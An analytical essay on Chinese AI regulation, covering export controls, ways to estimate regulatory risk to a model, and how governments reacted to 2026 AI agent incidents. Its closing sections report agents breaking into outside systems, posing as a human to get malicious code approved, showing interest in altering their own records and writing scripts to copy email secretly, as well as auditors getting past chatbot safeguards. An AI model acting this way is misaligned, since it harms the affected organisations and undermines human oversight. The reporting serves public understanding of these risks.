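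Driverless cars are a useful test of Zhang's argument, because China has promoted them heavily and local governments have much to gain from them. In March 2025, three students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. The Star reports that regulators then slowed approvals of autonomous driving systems, although carmakers had already begun preparing for mass production. The state acted on visible deaths despite its interest in the industry. Zhang's argument is more convincing for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, and most dangers of frontier models are still of this kind.

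### What holds officials back now

Competition with the United States makes any delay look dangerous. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, summed up the 2023 rules by saying that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race, which he finds in both countries. He disagrees with it, arguing that leads in AI are short and citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He adds that clear rules can attract investment. If he is right, China would lose less from regulation than its officials fear, but that fear will still influence their decisions.

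The shortage of advanced chips strengthens this fear. Washington restricted their export in October 2022. The early damage turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that met the rules. But nobody knew this when officials were softening the 2023 measures. A limit on training would now do more harm than in a country with plenty of chips, since a developer that lost several months could not easily buy extra computing power to catch up.

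The shortage could also give the state a quiet means of control. Since 2021 the NDRC has been building a national network to pool computing power, and part of it is meant to distribute capacity like a public utility, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. An agency that allocates scarce processors could slow a model's development by giving its developer fewer of them. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the network this way, and large companies also have their own computers.

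Open models are valuable to China at home and abroad. In 2024 many Chinese developers still built on Meta's Llama models and American software, and officials worried about losing access to them. Strong Chinese open models reduce this dependence and give foreign developers a reason to work with Chinese technology. They also let provinces build their own applications without paying to train a frontier model, which the Carnegie Endowment says few provinces could afford. Limiting open release would therefore hurt Chinese users too, unless they could get the weights another way. This may help explain why MOFCOM's draft offers open releases an automatic licence.

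The AI+ programme gives much of the bureaucracy a reason to protect this supply of models. In mid-2025 the Carnegie study called the programme a rallying cry without a detailed plan, but the State Council set adoption targets that August. Provinces have targets too, and Liaoning is aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials in these provinces can attract investment and impress their superiors by promoting the use of AI, but they gain little from being the first to restrict it.

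Cheng and Lim find that local governments mainly offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Shanghai and Shenzhen have regulations that call for advance assessment of high-risk AI, but Zhang notes that neither city explained how to decide which systems were high-risk. Local interests can weaken enforcement in this way, but they can't override a ministry's control over export licences or the CAC's filing process.

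Xi has supported both developing AI and controlling it. In a January 2026 speech, he compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, but also warned that it must not "spiral out of control". In practice, an official who proposed slowing Chinese developers would have to persuade more colleagues than one who proposed supporting them.

### When success invites restriction

Success can also make a company less free. After DeepSeek's R1 became famous in early 2025, the authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The Carnegie Endowment, which collected these reports, adds that officials told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling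 to the United States.

None of this stopped DeepSeek from training or publishing models. The authorities were guarding the people and knowledge behind R1, much as they later kept Meta from owning Manus. They probably would not have done this for a mediocre model. By similar reasoning, MOFCOM's October draft makes a top-ten world ranking one of the grounds for requiring a licence.

Success therefore makes some restrictions more likely and others less likely. Once hospitals, factories and ministries depend on a model, it is harder for officials to withdraw it or stop its developer from training the next one. But officials also have more reason to control who can buy the company, hire its engineers or obtain its training methods if foreign rivals want the same model. This account fits the record since early 2025 better than the claim that confidence leads to strictness, because officials have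 tightened control over transfers and particular products while continuing to promote AI itself.

These two interests conflict over open release, because a developer can't publish weights for Chinese users and keep them from foreigners. While American companies have better models, China loses relatively little by publishing, since the rivals it worries about most can learn only a limited amount from a weaker model. If a Chinese model took a clear lead, publishing it would give those rivals something they didn't already have. Officials would then have a much stronger reason to end the automatic licence, even if the model had caused no harm.

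## Estimating the regulatory risk to a particular model

The regulatory risk to a particular model depends on how likely the Chinese state is to delay, restrict or withdraw it, and how much damage this would do. Knowing when Beijing tends to tighten regulation is not enough to estimate this. Company lawyers mostly work out which rules apply, while investors and forecasters try to estimate the likelihood of different outcomes. None of them has good data, because Chinese agencies rarely publish refusals and may intervene in private. A step-by-step estimate is still useful because it shows which assumptions affect the result most.

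### What companies tell investors

Companies that list in Hong Kong describe their main risks in a prospectus. Before its January 2026 listing, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, according to The Star. Zhipu said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that failing to comply might have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

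MiniMax gave similar warnings before its own listing. It said authorities might make it restrict or discontinue features, and that governments in some markets might impose export controls or national security reviews on AI. MOFCOM proposed AI export controls about a year later, but nobody could have predicted them from this warning, because MiniMax also warned about earthquakes, exchange rates and the loss of key staff. Lawyers write these long lists partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so a risk's appearance on the list is weak evidence that it is likely.

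The figures in such disclosures are more informative. MiniMax estimated that a copyright lawsuit by US film studios could cost it up to $75 million, based on about 500 works at the legal maximum of $150,000 each. It also reported that its Talkie app lost about 16,800 downloads a day when Apple removed a version from its store in some places for two months. No legal maximum or clear precedent exists for calculating the cost of a blocked frontier model.

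Zhipu told investors that its models and agents had needed no regulatory approval, although public chatbots in China must go through the CAC's filing procedure. Both can be true if filing does not formally count as approval, but a reader who looked only for approvals would miss the filing requirement.

Prospectuses are more useful when compared over time. Zhipu also intends to list in Shanghai, Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. If its new prospectus describes the October export controls in detail, comparing it with the Hong Kong version will show which of those controls Zhipu's lawyers take seriously.

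### From exposures to measures

An estimate should start by defining "restricted" and setting a time limit, because a two-week delay is very different from a permanent ban and almost any model will face some official request eventually. It should then list what exposes the model to intervention and match each exposure to an agency and a measure.

| Exposure | Question about the model | Main agency | Likely measure |
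|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Could it influence opinion in China? | CAC | Delayed filing, or removal after launch |
| Capability | Could it help someone attack computers or make weapons? | MOFCOM and MOST | Export ban or licence |
| Size | Does it pass a threshold in the October draft? | MOFCOM and MOST | Export licence |
| Training data | Did the developer use core or important data? | MOFCOM and MOST | Export ban or licence |
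| Open weights | Will the developer publish them? | MOFCOM and MOST | Registration now; automatic licence under the draft |
| Foreign hosting | Will a foreign company hold the weights? | MOFCOM and MOST | Registration now; ordinary licence under the draft |
| Foreign ownership | Could a foreign investor gain control? | NDRC | Investment review |

A developer's own advertising is a good place to look for exposures that are easy to miss. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, far below the draft's threshold of 2 trillion. But Zhipu told investors that its models consistently ranked in the world's top ten by use on OpenRouter, a platform that offers API access to many models. The draft includes worldwide use among its possible ranking measures, so a similar unpublished model might need a licence despite its size.

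A company's exposure also changes from one model to the next. ChinaTalk noted in October that DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters and could reasonably be expected to pass 2 trillion with their next releases. An investor in one of these companies should assess the model the company is about to train as well as the one it sells today.

### TC260's draft grades

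On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications, which may soon give companies an official method for part of this work. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), a developer or operator would first classify an application by its setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy. An appendix to the standard lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, ethics, and what the draft calls cognition and derivative risks.

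The application then receives one of five grades based on the likelihood and severity of harm: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The overall grade is the highest level that applies.

The method grades applications, so one model could receive several grades. It might count as low risk when used as a shop's customer-service assistant, but as major risk when used as an agent that repairs a power company's network without supervision. Nobody knows in advance what people will build with a model, so the draft is of limited help in judging whether officials will let a developer publish it.

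The strictest-level rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it gives an application with one major risk the same grade as an application with five. Someone estimating a company's losses would want to count all five.

The standard would probably be a recommended one, but China Briefing suggests that regulators could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades, and that state-owned companies may ask for compliance in their tenders sooner. A company that understands the grades early could design a product to stay below a grade with expensive requirements.

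The timetable is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* (2026) both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. China Briefing takes the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. But 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, so 2027 may be an error for 2026. In that case, TC260 could finish the standard much sooner than companies expect.

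### Base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. One starting point is the 15 Chinese organisations that Jernite and colleagues found had published very large models on Hugging Face. There is no publicly known case of the state blocking such a release. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary block and one imaginary release to the record. This gives an estimated base rate of (0 + 1) / (15 + 2), or about 6 per cent.

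That figure is very rough. If every release had faced an 18 per cent chance of being blocked, 15 releases in a row would still have got through about one time in 20. The sample is also biased, because a model that officials had quietly blocked would not have appeared on Hugging Face. Most of these models also had fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

Other comparisons give very different estimates. The state intervened in the proposed sales of both TikTok and Manus, which suggests a high rate of intervention in foreign purchases of important Chinese AI products. But these cases are famous partly because the state intervened, and less publicized deals may have gone through without intervention. The 2020–2022 crackdown was the only campaign of its scale in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, which suggests perhaps a 10 per cent chance each year that another will begin. A forecaster should try several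 comparisons and be less confident if they disagree.

### How much each signal is worth

Current news should then move the estimate up or down. The signals below run from most to least valuable.

| Signal | Example | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed announcement | Export registration from 16 October 2026 | A duty exists and has a start date | Officials may enforce it lightly |
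| Consultation draft | The proposed catalogue entries | An agency wants a rule and has worked out its terms | The terms may change, and the start date is often unknown |
| Anonymous report | Reuters on MOFCOM's July meetings | Officials are discussing an idea | They may drop it, or may have leaked it to test reactions |
| State-media commentary | Criticism of news apps in 2017 | A subject has become politically sensitive | It rarely specifies a measure or a date |

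The CAC's drafts rank so high because final rules have followed them quickly. The CAC published drafts on recommendation algorithms in 2021, generative AI in 2023 and human-like AI in 2025, and issued a final version of each within about four months. The terms were less predictable, and the final rules on generative AI were much softer than the draft. Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda Partners who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes at the draft stage. A draft is therefore better evidence that a rule will come than of what the rule will require. MOFCOM may behave differently from the CAC.

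Anonymous reports were fairly accurate in 2026: five of the seven main ideas reported in July appeared in some form in MOFCOM's October draft. This is only one episode, but it suggests that careful reporting based on several sources justifies more than a token change to a risk estimate.

Official descriptions deserve less weight. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called the October revision routine, even though it included an unprecedented registration system.

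A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to make the adjustment, multiplying the odds of a restriction by how much more likely the signal would be if a restriction were coming than if it were not. Suppose the starting chance is 6 per cent, and an anonymous report is three times as likely when a restriction is coming. The report raises the odds from 6:94 to 18:94, which is a chance of about 16 per cent.

Forecasters can easily overdo this by counting the same information several times. In July the Financial Times named the same three companies as Reuters had, according to the summary in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). A forecaster who treated these two reports and the Wall Street Journal's as independent would multiply the odds by 27 and arrive at 63 per cent. If all three described the same discussions, the right answer would be much closer to 16 per cent.

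### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company has built an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the same size as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The model has strong cyber capabilities, and the company has not filtered its training data to reduce them. The company plans to offer a chatbot in China, sell API access at home and abroad, and publish the weights. Before publishing them, it wants to license them to a foreign cloud company that will pay for early access. A foreign fund also wants to buy a minority stake in the company.

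The table gives illustrative probabilities for each serious restriction over the next 12 months. Only a refusal, a withdrawal or a delay of at least three months counts as serious.

| Restriction | Agency | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot delayed or removed | CAC | 5% |
| Publication of the weights blocked or delayed | MOFCOM and MOST | 12% |
| Licence for the foreign cloud company refused or delayed | MOFCOM and MOST | 15% |
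| Foreign investment blocked or delayed | NDRC | 4% |
| Training of the next model halted | No clear agency | 1% |

The figure for publication is 12 per cent, double the base rate of 6 per cent, because of the model's cyber skills. It is no higher because in November Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a larger model that was also good at cyber tasks.

The risk to the cloud licence depends on two events. In this example, the assumed chance that the new catalogue takes effect before the deal with its size threshold intact is 75 per cent, and the assumed chance that MOFCOM then refuses or delays the licence is 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 15 per cent chance of refusal or delay. Estimating them separately keeps the forecaster from treating the draft as law and makes clear which number to change when MOFCOM publishes the final catalogue.

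The other three figures rest mostly on judgement. The CAC clears services routinely, but its refusal rate is unknown. Manus is an imperfect precedent because it was a full takeover, while the foreign fund wants a minority stake. The chance of a halt to training is low because there is no publicly known case and no agency clearly has the power to order one.

If the five restrictions were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 minus the chance of avoiding them all:

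1 − (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.99) = 0.32

The company would therefore face a 32 per cent chance of at least one serious restriction, about twice its largest single risk.

### When one alarm causes several restrictions

The independence assumption is probably wrong. A major cyberattack carried out with a Chinese model could stop publication, make MOFCOM refuse the cloud licence and lead other agencies to look harder at the company. A new campaign against technology companies could have a similar effect.

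A simple way to include this is to imagine two kinds of year. In one year out of ten, officials are alarmed and every restriction is five times as likely as in the table. In the other nine, they are calm and every restriction is a little over half as likely. The average chance of each restriction stays the same, but the combined results change.

| Result | Independent | With a shared alarm |
|---|---|---|
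| At least one restriction | 32% | 27% |
| Both publication and the cloud licence blocked or delayed | 1.8% | 5.0% |

The chance of at least one restriction falls because restrictions now cluster in the alarmed years, which leaves more years with none. But the chance of losing both publication and the cloud licence nearly triples. A company that assumes independence would slightly overestimate its chance of facing any restriction and badly underestimate its chance of facing several at once.

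Restrictions can also replace one another. If officials kept the weights in China, they might see less need to halt training. If no two restrictions ever happened together, the chance of at least one would be the sum of the five figures, 37 per cent. If the smaller risks occurred only when the largest did, the chance would be 15 per cent. These are the two extremes, so the five figures imply a chance between 15 and 37 per cent. A forecaster who reports "32 per cent" without that range overstates how precise the estimate is.

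### Weighing the damage

Suppose the company expects $100 million in revenue over the year: $20 million from the chatbot, $60 million from API access and $20 million from the cloud company. The losses below are also invented.

| Restriction | Chance | Revenue lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Publication | 12% | $15 million | $1.8 million |
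| Cloud licence | 15% | $20 million | $3.0 million |
| Foreign investment | 4% | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| Training | 1% | $30 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | | | $5.8 million |

Blocking publication of a model's weights reduces API revenue because open weights advertise the developer's paid service. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, said in *Launch of GLM-5.2* that the new open-weight model should increase use of its API. It did not say how much of the increase would come from the open weights, so the loss of $15 million, a quarter of the API revenue, is a guess.

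The expected loss is 5.8 per cent of revenue whether or not the restrictions are independent, as long as the losses do not overlap. But a shared cause greatly changes the spread of losses. In the example with a shared alarm, the average loss is about $3 million in a calm year and $29 million in a year of alarm. MiniMax told investors that it had no insurance against business interruption, so a company in its position would have to bear the larger loss itself.

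The cloud licence accounts for more than half of the expected loss, so the company should examine the assumption behind it first. It could also avoid the risk by serving the same customers through an API from China, which the draft does not control. The licence brings in an average of $17 million after accounting for the risk, so the API would be the better choice if it earned more.

Revenue is a poor measure of damage for a company that depends on investors' money. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025 and a net loss of $512 million. A blocked investment could hurt such a company more than a year without foreign sales, even though it looks like the smallest risk in the table, so a full estimate would include lost funding. Routine compliance hardly matters by comparison, since China Briefing reports that outside firms charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000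 to $11,000) to help with a generative AI filing.

### What share prices can show

Share prices offer a check on such estimates, because investors lose money if they misjudge the risk. An event study measures how far a share moved beyond what the wider market would explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily gain or loss when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from the months before the event. They then add up the abnormal returns over the few days in which investors learned the news. If a share with a β of 1.5 and an α of zero fell 7 per cent on a day when the market fell 2 per cent, its abnormal return would be −4 per cent.

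The clearest reported market reaction to possible Chinese intervention came on 24 September 2026, after The Information reported that regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data security. Anthropic had accused the two companies of routing sensitive data through its Claude models. Neither company was publicly traded, but Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 7.4 per cent and MiniMax's by 6.3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. Alibaba fell 4.2 per cent, and Tencent and Xiaomi fell about 2.5 per cent each.

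This suggests that investors saw the investigation as a risk to the whole industry. But the falls for Zhipu and MiniMax were measured at the day's lowest prices, and investors were also expecting a US–China agreement on AI at a coming summit. A portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital said the unclear scope of regulation had weakened sentiment.

A fall in share price is not enough to estimate how much more likely investors think a crackdown has become, because the fall also depends on how much value they expect a crackdown to destroy. If investors expected a crackdown to halve Zhipu's value, a fall of 7.4 per cent would mean they saw it as about 15 percentage points more likely than before. If they expected it to reduce Zhipu's value by only a fifth, the same fall would mean an increase of 37 points.

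The July and October export news is harder still to study, and apparently no one has published an event study of either. The Straits Times carried Reuters' first report at 7:35 a.m. on 8 July, before the Hong Kong market opened. Later that day Zhipu began selling about $4 billion of new shares at 7 to 13 per cent below the closing price, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). A fall on 9 July could therefore reflect the discount rather than export controls. Only trading on 8 July might be usable, and rumours of the sale could have affected that too.

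MOFCOM published its October draft on a Friday, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) appeared the next day, so many investors could react only after the weekend. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly completed the new registration, which was good news for MiniMax. The Hang Seng Tech index also fell sharply on 22 October over e-commerce regulation. A one-week window would mix the effects of the draft, the registration and the index's fall.

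Zhipu's rapid share price rise also complicates the estimate of α. The terms of the July sale imply a closing price of about HK$1,826, nearly 16 times the January offer price of HK$116, or an average gain of about 2.3 per cent per trading day. If a researcher estimated α from those months, an ordinary day on which the share price did not change could look like a loss of around 2 per cent. The researcher could set α to zero, but would have to justify that choice.

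Measuring share prices over short windows and comparing companies would help. If the export draft mattered, shares in developers with large foreign sales should have fallen more than shares in developers that sell mainly in China. Even that would show only what investors believed, and they know little more than anyone else about private talks with MOFCOM.

### Forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms could add a public record of who predicted well, but none appears to have resolved a question about whether Beijing would restrict a particular Chinese model. The closest substitutes are the informal estimates ChinaTalk's staff made in July about a Chinese equivalent to Mythos.

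The Brier score, a common way to judge such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If K3.1 Pro's release in November counts as an ordinary release, the three contributors who had given that outcome 20, 45 and 35 per cent score 0.64, 0.30 and 0.42. Someone who gave equal chances to an ordinary release, a staged release and secrecy would score 0.44. Two of the three did better, but one case is not enough to distinguish skill from luck. It is also debatable whether K3.1 Pro was the kind of model they had in mind.

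A useful forecasting question needs an outcome that people can check. People would disagree about the answer to "Will China restrict open-weight models in 2026?", because the registration duty applies to open release but DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within days. A better question is whether the next export catalogue will require an ordinary licence before a developer can publish weights, or whether the catalogue will take effect by 30 June 2027. Questions about secret orders are much harder to resolve. A forecasting platform would probably record "no" whenever outsiders didn't learn of an order, which would make Beijing look more lenient than it is.

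### Common misreadings

Some mistakes come from misreading a document's legal status. The October announcement contains both a registration duty that already applies and a licence requirement that is still a draft. A lawyer who treated it all as law would tell a client to apply for a licence that does not yet exist, while dismissing it all as a draft would lead the client to break the registration duty.

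Official silence about a model is also easy to misread. No agency publicly objected when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and none is known to have acted against the two code models that CAICT rated high risk in 2025. Officials may have examined those models and found them acceptable, but they may also not have looked, have disagreed about who was responsible, or have asked for changes in private. Silence after a release should somewhat lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk to the next similar model, but a company planning an export should still get written confirmation that its registration is complete.

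Similarly, the filing figures count only approvals, so they cannot be used to calculate a pass rate. The CAC counts services, and two services can run on the same model, although China Briefing describes the total at the end of 2025 as more than 700 "models". Law firms and filing agents see how their clients' applications turn out, including those the clients withdraw, so their records would be a better guide to the pass rate than the public total. However, clients who pay for help may be more likely to pass than those who apply alone.

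## How governments become alarmed under different political systems

The Chinese government's silence about a model is hard to interpret because outsiders rarely know what warnings officials have received. In the United States, politicians hear much of the bad news about AI in public and debate it there. In 2026, AI agents from American laboratories broke into outside systems, and the governments of China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom received much the same bad news within a few months. Their reactions suggest that a political system strongly affects how warnings reach leaders but has less effect on how seriously leaders take them.

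### How warnings reach the top

Chinese leaders rely heavily on confidential channels for warnings. Ministries and technical bodies report to their superiors, and expert advisers submit proposals. Journalists at Xinhua and other state outlets also write "internal references", which are reports for officials on subjects too sensitive to publish. Some warnings are public. A recent paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But an engineer who told a foreign reporter about a specific accident would face serious personal risk, and the National People's Congress does not question company heads in hostile public hearings.

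American politicians get confidential briefings too, but they also hear from people the government does not control. One Anthropic researcher quit in September and publicly called the AI race unsafe. Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They got past the safeguards of all four and, in under 12 hours, obtained information from each that would be useful for an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. An opposition senator had requested the audit, and the GAO published it in November.

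Britain relies more on testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) examines many frontier models before release, but only if their developers allow it. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI then said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By mid-October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that Britain had access to the latest models again, but for several weeks an ally had been able to cut off one of the government's best sources of information.

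The EU, China and some American states rely on legal duties. The table shows several deadlines for reporting an incident. The Chinese deadline comes from the CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Place | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China | Relatively serious cybersecurity incident at an ordinary network operator | 4 hours |
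| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

China's reporting deadline is the shortest, but it was written for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and a model that escaped without damaging a network might not have to be reported. All these reports go to the authorities, not the public. The CAC could therefore learn of an accident sooner than an American regulator would, but Chinese citizens might never hear about it.

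### Why sudden events matter

Governments often know about a danger for years before they act on it. John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews about US health and transport policy. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately. They occasionally come together in a short "policy window", which a crisis or an election can open. The people who benefit usually have a proposal ready, because the window leaves little time to write one.

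Thomas Birkland tested part of this idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how American politicians reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, causes or threatens concentrated harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 fits this definition well. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and passed a law 17 months after the spill. Birkland also found that events have more effect when an organised group is ready to use them. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, but there was largely no equivalent for hurricanes.

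A government that controls the news can prevent an accident from becoming a focusing event, because officials may hear about it long before the public does. They may still be alarmed, but they can choose when to react and don't have to explain a delay.

Elections can also weaken a government's incentive to prevent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential votes from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. A president who pays for AI testing and so prevents an accident may therefore gain no votes. Chinese leaders don't face such voters and could in principle prepare better. But they promote officials partly on visible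 results, and superiors, like voters, don't see the accidents that were prevented.

### Why officials hide bad news

The best-known Chinese example of hidden bad news is the early handling of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. According to Yanzhong Huang's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), a top-secret expert report reached the provincial health bureau in late January but lay unopened for three days because nobody authorized to read it was available. The province told the public about the outbreak on 11 February, by which time it had 305 cases and five deaths.

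The national authorities hid information too. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the health ministry admitted. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. Once the leadership could no longer deny the problem, it acted quickly and harshly. Secrecy rules and officials who expected punishment for bad results had caused the delay.

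Better measurement can reduce this problem. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines China's automation of its air pollution monitors, which made the readings harder for local officials to alter. Reported levels of one common pollutant immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. An AI regulator that tests models itself would have a similar advantage over one that relies on companies' reports. China's filing system mostly relies on companies' reports, since providers can assess their own services.

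Chinese officials respond to some kinds of pressure from below. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. Each was written as if from a citizen in financial trouble who wanted help obtaining a welfare payment. The researchers randomly added either nothing or a sentence saying that the writer and others might take collective action, that the writer might complain to higher officials, or that the writer was a loyal, long-standing Party member.

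About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Threatening collective action raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain to higher officials raised it by slightly less. Claiming party loyalty made no clear difference. Counties that faced the threat of collective action were also more likely to answer publicly.

Random assignment rules out most other explanations, so this is strong evidence about county welfare offices, but it is weaker evidence about national ministries and frontier AI. If the same incentives apply, layoffs would alarm local officials faster than a flaw in a model would. Laid-off workers can gather outside a government building or petition Beijing, while only a few engineers may understand the flaw, and they depend on their employer.

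### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 allow a comparison of all four governments. The table gives the main disclosures.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 3 and 8 days |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
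| Agents misbehaved in AISI's own tests | Date not public | AISI in early August | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki | May and June | Unclear; widely known by September | About 3 months |
| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly | Autumn | OpenAI on 18 November | A few weeks |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke publicly before OpenAI did. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and told the public two days later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. More detail came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that none of the about 1,200 agents working on a set of hacking tests alerted a human to the break-in, and that METR found at least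 a fifth of them showed interest in altering their own records.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The press agency Anadolu dated the earliest faulty tests to April. AISI disclosed that during its own tests, one agent invented identities and posed as a human to persuade someone to approve malicious code on a live website. AISI stopped the agent, and the attempt failed.

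The email scripts did no harm because the agent never ran them. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

American companies disclosed several incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The news came out anyway because victims, researchers and a foreign institute could all publish what they knew. A Chinese company would have similar reasons to stay quiet, and officials could also stop the others from speaking.

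### What the four governments said

The White House reacted first, but cautiously. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, an official said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Members of Congress reacted much more forcefully, proposing bills within days on emergency shutdowns and independent audits. Senator Mark Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and then cited the incident as proof that such tests were necessary (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). His case closely matches Kingdon's account of a proposal that exists before the opportunity to advance it.

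Members of both parties soon criticized the administration. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both blamed its limited response on its close ties to technology companies. The companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August demanding explanations from the two companies.

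The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR was the kind of organised expert community that Birkland found useful after earthquakes.

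Trump told a technology conference in mid-September that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", though he added that "we have to be careful". In November his AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI attacks. The administration had apparently become more concerned about such attacks while Trump still dismissed the risk of an AI takeover.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI first noticed the activity on 19 July, it must have told them within about two days. The officials sounded calm and presented the incidents as evidence for the AI Act, whose enforcement powers over the most capable models began on 2 August.

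On 29 August the Commission's AI Office used those powers to send its first formal, legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents were being tested, as Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

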